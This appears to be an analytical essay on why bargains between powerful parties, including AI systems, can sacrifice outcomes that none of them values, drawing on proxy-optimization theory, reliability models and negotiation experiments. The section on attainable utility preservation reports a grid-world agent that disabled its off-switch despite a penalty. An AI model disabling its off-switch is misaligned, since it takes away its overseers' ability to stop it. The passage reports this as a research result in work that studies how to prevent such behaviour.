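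It would be better to stop optimizing when going further starts to do harm. Suppose the website from the previous section starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.78 each, which uses the whole budget of 100. The total is 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total to 20, when all four attributes reach 5. Continuing the shift then lowers the total to 14.1.

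Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of the early gain. If the proxy includes the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of resources) and the robot does not waste resources, then near the starting point every improvement in the proxy also makes people better off. A person can repeat such gains by updating the proxy, provided the robot does not change the world faster than the person can react.

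Neth discusses a less demanding policy of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. This only requires somebody to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard, because the damage may be delayed or may come from something unrelated, such as a natural disaster. The policy is harder still to apply to a bargain, because the advertiser and the publisher both gain from every further cut and so do not want to stop at 5. Whoever stops them must care about diversity or well-being and be able to block the deal, which in effect makes that person another party.

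### What a faint concern buys

Complete indifference is a strong assumption. The townspeople may like herons a little, and so value a unit of water in the marsh a tenth as much as a unit in their taps. This is a *faint concern*, a positive but very small weight on a dimension.

If utility is linear, so that each unit is worth as much as the one before, the marsh still gets nothing. Moving a unit from the marsh to the taps loses the town 0.1 and gains it 1, so the town would keep doing it until the marsh was dry. But the Nash bargaining solution does change. Without a deal, the town has 20 units of water and a marsh worth another 6 to it, for a total of 26. For both sides to gain equally, the town must then get 53 units and the farmers 47. The town gets three more units of water because it values the herons, but this does not help the herons.

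The result depends on how value and cost behave when little of something is left. The table shows what happens if the parties maximize a weighted sum over three dimensions, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and treat the two strongly valued dimensions equally.

| Utility and budget | Each strongly valued dimension | Faintly valued dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, amounts sum to 100 | 50 | 0 |
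| Logarithmic utility, amounts sum to 100 | 47.6 | 4.8 |
| Linear utility, squares sum to 100 | 7.05 | 0.7 |

With logarithmic utility, each halving of a quantity lowers utility equally, however little is left. The parties therefore never reduce anything they value to zero, and each dimension gets a share in proportion to its weight. The faint dimension's share here is 0.1/2.1, or 4.8%. When the squares of the quantities must sum to 100, a small amount of one dimension takes very little from the others. Raising the faint dimension from 0 to 0.7 uses only half a unit of the 100 and lowers each of the other two by about 0.02.

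A faint concern can protect part of something that indifference would leave unprotected, but that part may be too small. Here the marsh still shrinks from 60 units to 4.8, a 92% cut. If herons need at least 10 units to breed, the town's concern saves some wet land but not a breeding site.

Weak concerns can also add up, because everyone benefits from the same marsh. Suppose eleven towns shared the river and each valued a unit in the marsh at a tenth of a unit of its own. If each gave up one unit, the marsh would gain 11, which is worth 1.1 to every town. All of them would be better off, but each would prefer that only the other ten gave, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

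### The cost of wrong weights

An outside observer may think the marsh deserves much more weight than the parties give it. Under logarithmic utility, there is an exact formula for what the observer loses. Let *p*ᵢ be the observer's weight on dimension *i*, and *q*ᵢ the weight that the deal reflects, with each set of weights scaled to sum to 1. The observer wants each dimension to get a share *p*ᵢ of the budget, but it gets *q*ᵢ. The loss is the difference in the observer's utility between the two divisions:

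Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ − Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The right-hand side is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. It is zero only when the two sets match.

Suppose the observer gives the fields, the town and the marsh equal weight. If the deal uses weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, the loss is 0.41. For this observer, that is as bad as losing a third of the valley's water and dividing the rest perfectly. If the parties' weight on the marsh falls to 0.01, the loss is 1.13, which is like losing 68% of the water. At 0.001, the loss is 1.90, which is like losing 85%. Each tenfold cut in the marsh's weight adds about 0.77, so the loss grows without limit as the weight approaches zero.

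If an observer thinks a completely dry marsh is a serious but limited loss, their utility is not logarithmic, and the damage levels off for them. Until it does, the difference between a small weight and a tiny one matters under the formula, though it is easy to treat both as "not caring much".

### When the loss makes things worse overall

Someone who values an ignored dimension could still be better off losing it if the gains elsewhere are large enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem uses compactness to identify the cases where optimization does unlimited harm, but Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition.

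His example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below 0, they must satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the value of a state is *x* + *y*. Optimizing happiness alone leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. If both features start at 3, the value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to show that optimization will leave people worse off than they started. The lower bound may stop the loss in the ignored feature before it outweighs the gain in the other.

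Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If every state is worth at least some level *m*, then the set of feasible states worth at least *m* includes every feasible state. The definition of compactness ignores the features' lower bounds, so this set extends forever and cannot be compact. Neth shows that this has little to do with the actual problem by passing *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. People rank the states exactly as before, and optimizing happiness still destroys beauty, but compactness now fails.

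He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the present.

Full optimization puts every omitted feature at its lower bound. If Minimal Balance holds, the result is therefore not the best outcome, and if Actual Balance holds, the result is worse than the status quo. In the example, Actual Balance holds when both features start at 3 and fails when they start at 2. A person can apply Actual Balance by ranking states, without putting numbers on how good each one is.

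An observer might score the valley by adding the square roots of its three amounts of water, so that each extra unit matters less than the last. The present valley scores 16.7, and the best possible valley with a dry marsh scores 14.1. Actual Balance holds for this observer, who judges the dam a mistake. Actual Balance fails for an observer who counts every unit equally, since that observer sees no loss.

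Neth supports Minimal Balance by picturing features as negotiators. It seems plausible that the best deal for all of them would leave something for at least one feature that the proxy omits. This is a good way to think about what a fair outcome would include, but the marsh cannot take part in real bargaining.

He supports Actual Balance with the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This argument is weaker for things nobody values. The marsh has 60 units because nobody has built a dam yet, and other such things may have disappeared long before the parties started bargaining.

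### Valuing everything is not enough

Making sure that somebody values each dimension does not always protect it. The town with its faint concern for the marsh still drains it. Cross and colleagues give a simple example of two objectives that differ only in their trade-offs. People value 2*a* + *b* and an AI values *a* + 2*b*, so the AI will tend to choose states with more *b* than people would like.

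By their theorem, at least one objective that rises with every attribute leads to the worst point on the Pareto frontier. On the website with the squared budget, that point still has a total of 10. With the cost function 2^*s* and attributes that can fall to −100, the frontier includes a state with one attribute at 7 and the other three at −100, for a total of −293. The deal that ignored two attributes altogether ended at −188, so an objective that includes every attribute can do worse than one that leaves out half.

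A proxy of this kind can reach the very worst feasible state only if there is a state from which every move raises one attribute and lowers another. Cross and colleagues consider such a set of options possible but not very natural.

Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a model with continuous world states, an AI's valuation can match people's almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the state people like least. A sufficiently strong optimizer will find that spike. They acknowledge that this proxy is contrived, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. For bargains, the ordinary problem of low weights seems more worrying than the spike, because people often have faint concerns.

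### Rivals and respect

One of Carlsmith's possible reasons for hope was that rivals keep one another from the most extreme stage of optimization. He could not think of a compelling example, and he notes that the most an agent can get always depends on its options anyway. In the valley, the farmers stop the town from taking 70 units, but this affects only how the two divide the water. Neither side can build the dam alone, which helps protect the marsh until they agree.

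Carlsmith also considers the idea that agents with different values "rub up against each other", as species do in an ecosystem, and that this produces something healthier than each agent optimizing its own plot. He thinks the idea deserves more work but does not see why the result would be better for someone left out. It could be better for them if contact changes what the parties care about. For example, a farmer who marries into a fishing family may come to love herons. But contact can also make the farmers and the town more alike, and then they may value fewer things between them than before.

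A more promising reply compares one selfish person with the rest of humanity, which has billions of times more power and does not share this person's aims. Humanity still usually leaves the person some money and freedom, because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people, so the person can have quite a good life by their own standards. People might do similarly well among much more powerful AI systems if those systems also respected others' autonomy.

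A party with this kind of respect can protect things it does not know about. Suppose the town believes that the fishing families downstream should have 15 units of water to use as they wish. If the families love the herons, they can leave the water in the marsh, and the town does not need to know why. A town that cared only about the families' income might pay them for the lost fish and take the water, leaving the herons less safe.

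This works only for outsiders whom the town recognizes and who can use what it gives them. Herons and people not yet born cannot claim a share. The share may also be too small, since 15 units are little help to a marsh that needs 30. The selfish person in the example has courts and police to turn to, and lives among people who want the same protection for themselves. Parties with nothing to fear from anyone would need some other reason to respect outsiders, and even now negotiators may not much respect people outside the deal.

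### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Researchers have tested a related idea on single AI agents. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed that an agent should do its task while preserving its ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. They called this *attainable utility preservation*. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the score the agent could expect on that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. In the later version of the method, the agent's reward for action *a* is

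task reward − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder, so it should change many of these scores. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, the agent could resist being switched off at no cost, because staying on increases what it can achieve.

The first experiments used small grids. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good, and five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to learn this. In another, an agent without a planning model disabled its off-switch despite the penalty. The penalty compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for a single step. After doing nothing for that step, the agent could still disable the switch, so the two options looked almost the same.

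In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved on to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and the agent earns points by creating grey cells in marked places or by removing red ones. The grid also contains patterns of green cells, which are an ignored dimension because they don't affect the task reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted.

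They used only one auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the reward for that goal. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the other agent's | Task reward |
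|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The choice of auxiliary goal mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random function of the screen, side effects fell by 48% on the task with random yellow cells but only slightly on the other three. They also tried penalizing every change from the starting state. With this penalty, the agent protected the green cells better on two tasks but earned less reward, and it usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random.

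Turner and colleagues suspect the method works because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue one goal tends to preserve its ability to pursue others. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one.

These are small experiments from 2020 with one agent in a simple game, but they show that a general concern for keeping options open can protect something nobody specified. But the agent was preserving its own options, and a bargain that protected the fishing families would have to preserve theirs. Draining the marsh might take away the families' livelihood while hardly changing what the farmers and the town can do. The parties would also have to decide how much weight to give the penalty, since in SafeLife a strong enough penalty made the agent stop moving entirely.

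## How the odds of a shared blind spot depend on the parties' independence

The marsh has no defender only if every party is indifferent to it. How likely that is depends on how many parties there are and how much each one ignores, but most of all on whether they ignore the same things. A small probability model with made-up numbers illustrates why.

Suppose 200 outcome dimensions matter by some outside observer's standard, and each party *misses* (is indifferent to) a fifth of them, or 40. If a second party's misses are independent of the first's, it misses a fifth of those 40, so both miss 8. If each of *m* parties misses a dimension independently with probability *p*, they all miss it with probability *p*^*m*. For five parties this is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.064 expected shared misses among the 200 dimensions. That is about one shared blind spot per sixteen such bargains.

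### A common cause

Now suppose that something can make all the parties miss the same dimension. They may come from the same culture, or have learned about the world from the same records. Let this happen with probability *c* = 0.05, and keep each party's overall miss rate at 0.2, so that no party ignores more than before. When the common cause is absent, each party misses a dimension independently with probability *q*. Then 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.2, so *q* is about 0.158. The chance that all *m* parties miss a dimension is

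*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*m*

For five parties this comes to about 0.0501, or 10 dimensions in 200.

| Parties | Shared misses if independent | Shared misses with the common cause | Effective number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 14.7 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 10.0 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 10.0 | 1.86 |

The *effective number of parties* is the number of independent parties, each with the same miss rate *p*, that would produce as many shared misses. If *P* is the chance that all the actual parties miss a dimension, the effective number is ln *P* / ln *p*. For the five parties with a common cause, ln 0.0501 / ln 0.2 is about 1.9. Adding parties cannot lower the chance of a shared miss below *c*.

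Even with a common cause as rare as *c* = 0.001, the expected number of shared misses among five parties would be 0.26, four times the number for five independent parties.

The effective number is useful only for comparing groups with the same miss rate. If each party missed half the dimensions and *c* stayed at 0.05, the effective number could be as high as 4.3, but the parties would still leave at least 10 dimensions uncovered.

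### Backup pumps and juries

Engineers who design backup systems have the same problem. One flood or one faulty maintenance procedure can disable all of a reactor's pumps, even if each pump rarely fails. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes several models of such shared failures. The simplest, the *beta-factor model*, assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures come from events that disable the whole group. Here that fraction is 0.05/0.2, or a quarter, and the chance that all five components fail is 0.05 + 0.15⁵, which again is about 0.0501.

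Another model in the handbook has the same form as the formula above. In it, "lethal shocks" disable every component, while lesser shocks give each component its own chance of failing. The original version included only the lesser shocks and tended to underestimate how often large groups failed together, so engineers added the lethal ones. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, still count it among the standard models.

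The formula may also be too pessimistic for large groups. According to the handbook, records from nuclear plants show that common-cause events do not always disable every component. The beta-factor model is reasonably accurate for up to three or four components but generally overstates the danger for more. Similarly, a shared culture might blind most parties to a dimension but leave one who still cares about it.

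Jury theorems, which calculate how often a group of voters reaches the right answer, have a similar limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots do not make votes independent, because jurors who never speak to one another have still heard the same witnesses. If the shared evidence is misleading in 5% of cases and helpful in the rest, even an enormous jury will be wrong about 5% of the time. Unlike a jury, which goes wrong whenever most of its members do, a bargain can protect a dimension that only one party defends, provided that party can block the deal and cares enough to do so.

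### Why correlation is not enough

It would be convenient to work out the shared misses from how similar the parties are in pairs. In the common-cause model, the correlation between any two parties' misses is 0.21, which looks mild. A standard formula for the effective size of a correlated group, *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of parties and *r* is the average correlation, gives 2.7 for the five parties. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula to show that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

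The formula describes how much information a group's average contains, but a shared blind spot depends on the chance that every party misses the same thing. Two groups can have the same correlation but very different blind spots. In one classic jury model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) translates that kind of influence into correlations. Suppose each of the five parties copies a leader 46% of the time and otherwise judges alone, and the leader also misses a fifth of the dimensions. The correlation between parties is again 0.21, but they share only 2.4 misses instead of 10, because usually at least one party departs from the leader. Measuring what a group overlooks therefore means counting the joint misses directly.

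### Some things are easier to miss

Parties can overlook the same things even if they haven't copied anyone and have no common background. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification, so that a majority vote can correct one program's error. They let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never meet.

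Outcome dimensions surely differ in this way too, because some are much harder to measure than others. Suppose that each party misses each of 10 hard-to-measure dimensions, out of 200 in total, with probability 0.9, and misses the others just often enough to keep its overall miss rate at 0.2. With five parties, an average of 5.9 dimensions are missed by all of them. With twenty parties the average falls to 1.2, so adding parties helps, but those twenty cover only about as much as three independent parties.

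### One unusual party

Parties can share fewer blind spots than independent ones would if each tends to catch what the other misses. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses an experiment in which students searched two railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students checked the code and 36 tested how the programs behaved. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers missed another.

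From these individual results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs would miss. Two checkers would both miss 25.3% of the faults in that program, and two testers 32.9%. A checker and a tester would both miss 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent. In the first program, the mixed pair would miss slightly more than expected under independence, but still less than two checkers or two testers would. If one method is much weaker, however, using the better one twice can find more faults than combining the two.

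In the common-cause model, five similar parties leave 10 dimensions uncovered. Adding a sixth party that the common cause does not affect reduces this to 2 if the new party also misses a fifth of all dimensions. If the new party cares about only a tenth of all dimensions, the number uncovered still falls to 9, which a hundred more similar parties could not achieve. Two unrelated parties alone leave 8 uncovered, fewer than any number of similar parties would.

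A new party improves coverage of the 200 dimensions only if it values something the others miss and the observer thinks matters. A party that wants only paperclips is unusual, but it would not improve coverage.

### Ease of agreement against coverage

Adding unusual parties makes deals harder to reach. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) uses the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree before a change can happen, and argues that the potential for change falls as veto players become more numerous and less alike.

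Part of the reason is that the parties can all agree to sacrifice a dimension that none of them values. The five similar parties have about 10 such dimensions on average, and the independent ones have 0.064. The advertiser and the publisher on the website made all their gains this way. A group that agrees easily may have more dimensions it can sacrifice while harming only outsiders.

Similar parties agree easily when they want the same outcome for everyone, but they may not when each wants the same scarce thing for itself. The farmers and the town have to haggle because each wants only water for itself. Parties with different priorities can often trade, each giving up what it values less.

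Vetoes preserve bad situations as well as good ones. If an old canal were already draining the marsh, a large and varied group might never agree to close it. Broader coverage is most valuable when the current situation is acceptable and the proposed change is hard to reverse, as with the dam.

### Who has a veto

Only parties who can refuse a deal add to coverage. Suppose five independent parties attend the talks, but three can only comment. The other two decide, and on average they leave 8 dimensions uncovered, compared with 0.064 if all five had vetoes. The parties with vetoes may want to keep the others from getting them, for the same reason that the advertiser and the publisher would rather keep the regulator out.

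The way parties gain power can be a common cause of their blind spots. If only owners of water rights can join the valley's talks, everyone there is likely to care about water, however varied the valley's people are. A survey of the whole population could then find a great deal of concern for herons that has no effect on the bargain.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts every miss equally, but some dimensions matter far more than others. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where a method that finds many small faults may do little for reliability. People can miss even the things that matter most to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list what mattered to them in choosing a business school, and then to tick the objectives that mattered on a list of 28. Among the 62 students who completed the task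 correctly, the average number ticked was 13.6, including 7.6 that they had not thought of themselves. Of these students, 71% had left at least one of their own top five objectives off their original lists, and 10% had left out the most important one.

That is a miss rate of 56%, much higher than the model's 20%. Five independent parties who each missed 56% of the dimensions would leave 11 of the 200 uncovered, about as many as the common cause does. But a list was enough to remind the students of things they already cared about. It would not help with a party that sees "herons" on the list and still does not care about them.

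Parties can also care about something to different degrees. Reliability engineers face a similar problem with a pump that delivers less than its full flow, since whether it counts as working depends on where they set the threshold. If a party that cares too little to save the herons' breeding site counts as missing it, the miss rate rises. An increase from 0.2 to 0.4 makes it 32 times as likely that all five independent parties will miss the site.

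The number of misses also depends on how the observer divides up the world. Listing herons, frogs and reeds separately can turn one shared miss into three, while broad categories can hide shared misses. Littlewood and colleagues sorted the 16 faults from both programs into two broad classes and treated all the faults in a class as equally hard. The estimated share of faults that two checkers would both miss fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, because the classes hid the especially difficult faults. Similarly, every party in the valley might say that it values nature, though none would give up any water for the marsh.

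## Experiments on negotiators and people outside the deal

The probability model used invented numbers for how much each party ignores. Psychologists and economists have measured part of the real behaviour by observing how negotiators treat outsiders whose interests they can see. In some of these experiments, negotiators can help outsiders without giving anything up, while in others every point an outsider gains is a point lost by one of the negotiators. The proof's prediction of a minimum applies only when there is such a trade-off, so the two kinds of results need to be interpreted separately.

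### When helping costs nothing

*Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 458 students in Germany. The students played trading-post managers who had to agree with another post on the delivery of eight goods. Their agreement also affected neighbouring posts, which had no say in it. The negotiators had a table of what each possible outcome was worth to those neighbours.

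In Experiment 2, 31 pairs negotiated face to face for 25 minutes. For each good, they chose one of five options, ranging from the best for one negotiator to the best for the other. On four of the goods, the negotiators had different priorities, so both could gain by trading concessions. On the other four, one negotiator's gain was exactly the other's loss, but the neighbours cared more about some outcomes than others. For example, a pair could use stone and iron, two of these goods, to help the neighbours without either negotiator losing out.

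| Deal on stone and iron | First negotiator | Second negotiator | Neighbours' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle option on both | 280 | 280 | 800 |
| First gets their way on iron, second on stone | 280 | 280 | 960 |
| First gets their way on stone, second on iron | 280 | 280 | 640 |

All three deals pay the negotiators the same, so a pair that cared even slightly about the neighbours would choose the one worth 960 to them.

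Over all eight goods, the pair's joint score and the neighbours' score could each range from 2,400 to 3,040. The pairs averaged 2,836 for themselves and 2,741 for the neighbours, which is 68% and 53% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Zhang and colleagues call this gap the *proximity effect*. It appeared even though the negotiators knew the neighbours' priorities from the start and had to discover each other's by talking. They had also read that they might return in six months to negotiate with the neighbours, who would know about the first deal.

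A pair that ignored the neighbours would be as likely to make the trade that helps them as the one that hurts them. The neighbours would then average 2,720 points, the same as if every good were settled at the middle option. The actual average was only 21 points higher, or about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

Pushing the neighbours down to the minimum of 2,400 would not have earned the pair any points, because no shared resource limit linked the pair's joint score to the neighbours'. Indifferent negotiators therefore had no reason to do it, just as the farmers and the town have no reason to deface carvings on a cliff. So although the neighbours ended far above the minimum the theory predicts, the result supports the theory's first step, that parties protect mainly what they care about. It doesn't test what happens when the parties gain from an outsider's loss.

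The pairs also missed about a third of the gains available to themselves, whereas the proof describes parties who have no improvements left to make. Their performance bonus was only a chance at one of six vouchers worth €50 in total.

### What made negotiators pay attention

Experiment 1 counts against the explanation that the proximity effect occurs simply because a person across the table is hard to ignore. Its 76 participants worked alone online and wrote offers to an imaginary counterpart. The useful trade-offs were with the counterpart for half of them and with a neighbouring post for the rest. Somebody who valued the counterpart and the neighbour equally would have produced the same total for all three posts in either case. The participants reached 65% of the attainable range when the trade-offs helped the counterpart and 56% when they helped the neighbour. This difference is weak evidence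 on its own (*p* = 0.049), but it is in the same direction as the face-to-face results.

Experiment 3 varied what the neighbours wanted. For some of its 105 pairs, the neighbours did better when the negotiators did better, and for others the neighbours did worse when the negotiators did better. The table gives the average total for everyone affected, which could range from 3,440 to 4,800.

| Neighbours' interests | Trade-offs could help the negotiators | Trade-offs could help the neighbours |
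|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the negotiators' | 4,471 | 4,173 |
| Aligned with the negotiators' | 4,524 | 4,461 |

With opposed neighbours, the gap was 298 points. With aligned neighbours it was 63, small enough to be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the proposals that pairs made while negotiating, from −16 if every concession went against the relevant priorities to +16 if every concession fitted them. When only the neighbours could benefit, pairs scored 7.05 for aligned neighbours and 0.41 for opposed ones. Pairs that wanted to hurt opposed neighbours would have scored well below zero, so the negotiators seem to have been indifferent to them rather than hostile.

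Zhang and colleagues conclude that negotiators can take outsiders into account but often lack the motive. That seems mostly right, though the aligned task may also have been easier. A negotiator can help outsiders who want the same things by pushing hardest for the goods they value most. Helping outsiders with opposed interests also requires working out which goods to concede. Either way, the outsiders who most needed help got the least. The fishing families below the marsh are in that position, because their fishery depends on water that the farmers and the town want.

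Experiment 4 was designed to give negotiators a motive to consider the neighbours. All the neighbours were opposed, and 55 pairs took part. Before the talks, half the pairs answered questions about their future dealings with the neighbours, including how the neighbours' decisions might affect their own trading post. The other pairs answered questions about the goods. The questions about future dealings raised the neighbours' score from 1,814 to 1,921 and left the negotiators' own score almost unchanged, at 2,091 compared with 2,079. The gap between the negotiators' and neighbours' scores shrank by about a third, from 266 points to 170.

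This is encouraging because the prompt took little effort and the improvement left nobody worse off. But the questions drew attention to what the neighbours might later do to the negotiators. They would give negotiators less reason to consider outsiders who can never return a favour or take revenge, such as herons or people not yet born.

Pooling all four experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimate the proximity effect at 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.1) on a scale where 100 is the best possible outcome. Good trade-offs could add 50 points, so the effect is about a tenth of the available gain. The effect could be larger where a deal imposes burdens on outsiders, such as pollution or debt. These experiments involved only benefits, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which negotiators became more selfish when dividing burdens.

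### When the outsider's share is there for the taking

An older experiment comes closer to the conditions of the proof. In an ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1993, published in a journal in 1998), Güth and van Damme added a third player who makes no decisions.

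The players were 216 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each round, a proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among the three players in multiples of 5, with at least 5 points for each player. If the responder rejected the division, all three got nothing. This game has a fixed budget that everyone's share comes from and a minimum share for the passive player, both of which Experiment 2 lacked.

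Güth and van Damme varied what the responder could see before deciding. When responders saw the whole division, proposers in the later rounds gave them about 40 points, gave the passive player about 10, and kept about 70. When responders saw only their own share, they still got about 40, but the passive player's share fell almost to the minimum of 5. Proposers gave the passive player less as they gained experience and as the monetary incentives grew.

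When no one with a veto could see the outsider's share, it ended up very near the lower bound. The responder, who held a veto, got eight times as much as the outsider. The proposers were people rather than ideal optimizers, and the stakes were only a few guilders, but after a few rounds of practice they had moved most of the way to the proof's end point.

Güth and van Damme think the passive player got an extra 5 points under full information because proposers expected responders to stand up for the passive player. If the points had reflected a faint concern on the proposers' part, that concern should have survived when the responder could no longer see the passive player's share. But the responders rarely stood up for the passive player. They rejected 39 of 540 proposals, and experienced responders never rejected one purely for the passive player's sake. The passive player apparently gained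 the 5 points from the proposers' mistaken belief about the responders.

In a further condition, responders saw only the passive player's share. Proposers then gave the passive player more than they gave the responder, whose share shrank towards the minimum. A very low share for the passive player suggested a greedy proposer, and a high one could look like false generosity, so responders sometimes rejected both. Among the students who rotated through all three conditions, responders rejected 18 of 108 proposals in this condition, compared with 1 when they saw everything and 3 when they saw only their own share. As with the herons below the boating stretch, the passive player was protected only as long as the visible share was linked to something else that mattered to the responder, in this case the responder's own share.

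Results from later versions of the game are consistent with this. In *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008) told only the proposer how much there was to divide and varied whether the players came from one place or three. They again found several regularities from earlier experiments. A literature review in *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* also reports that passive players mostly receive comparatively small amounts.

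### Parasitic value creation

Max Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School, uses the term *parasitic value creation* for deals whose gains come at outsiders' expense. *Dealmaking*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes it as negotiators' tendency to focus so narrowly on benefits for those at the table that they overlook harm to everyone else. Collusion between bidders is an example. Negotiation courses often teach people to "create value" by finding trades that help both sides, but some of that value may be transferred from people outside the deal rather than created.

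The students in Experiment 2 missed a chance to help the neighbours, but they gained nothing from the neighbours' low score. By contrast, the advertiser and the publisher on the website made all their gains by reducing diversity and well-being. The website is the greater concern for anyone who wants to protect outsiders, because the parties there have a reason to keep doing this.

One of Bazerman's examples shows that a second party can make things worse for outsiders. The drug company Merck sold two effective but slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, and kept manufacturing them under contract. Ovation then raised the prices at least tenfold. Merck could have raised the prices itself, but the Program on Negotiation suggests that the sale let both companies profit while sparing Merck the bad publicity.

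If this reading is correct, public anger had acted as a weak veto on behalf of patients, and it restrained Merck more than Ovation. The deal moved the decision to the company with less reputation to lose, so adding a party removed a constraint. People who hope that several powers will restrain one another usually expect each new party to add one.

In experiments by Bazerman, Neeru Paharia and two colleagues, participants were more forgiving of a price increase that followed a sale to another firm than of a much smaller direct increase by the original owner. Another group, who compared the two cases side by side, did see the indirect increase as a problem. People outside a deal who rely on public disapproval may therefore lose it when the deal has enough steps, unless someone compares the deal with a more direct one.

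Bazerman advises negotiators to ask whether an agreement produces a net gain for society. He doesn't think they must abandon every deal that harms somebody. The Merck sale would fail this test if the patients' losses exceeded the companies' gains, but negotiators can apply it only to losses they know about and are willing to count.

### Language models at the table

Researchers have run many bargaining experiments with language models, but no one appears to have run one like that of Zhang and colleagues with models as the negotiators. Most of this work compares models with people or with one another in controlled games, according to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). The usual scores don't count effects on outsiders. In *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, a deal's value consists of its utility to each of the parties, so a model's score would not fall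 if its deal ruined a neighbour.

The closest experiments concern parties who are present but can't refuse a deal. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. Ali ran 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each under two message conditions, which gave 24 offers per voting rule.

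Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left some group worse off than it would have been without a deal. Under unanimity only 2 passed, and both helped everyone. Requiring three votes on the majority-rule ballots would have blocked all 15. The outvoted group had a representative who could speak and vote, but without a veto the representative could do little to protect it.

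A second set of games used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and always required unanimity. In one game, a failed vote would leave the three groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer put forward one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no and the other two voted yes, so the groups got 41, 42 and 42. The third representative, like the experienced responders in Tilburg, did not object to another group's loss.

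Ali's instructions made the representatives indifferent to the other groups. The games therefore show what indifferent negotiators do under different rules, but provide little evidence of how much a model would care about those groups without such instructions.

The experiments do suggest an easy way to find better deals. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would help everyone, yet only 6 games ended with such a plan. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. A similar count could include outside parties. But Ali's proposers had a selfish reason to look at the count, because they needed all three votes. They could safely ignore whether an outsider gained, because the outsider would have no vote.

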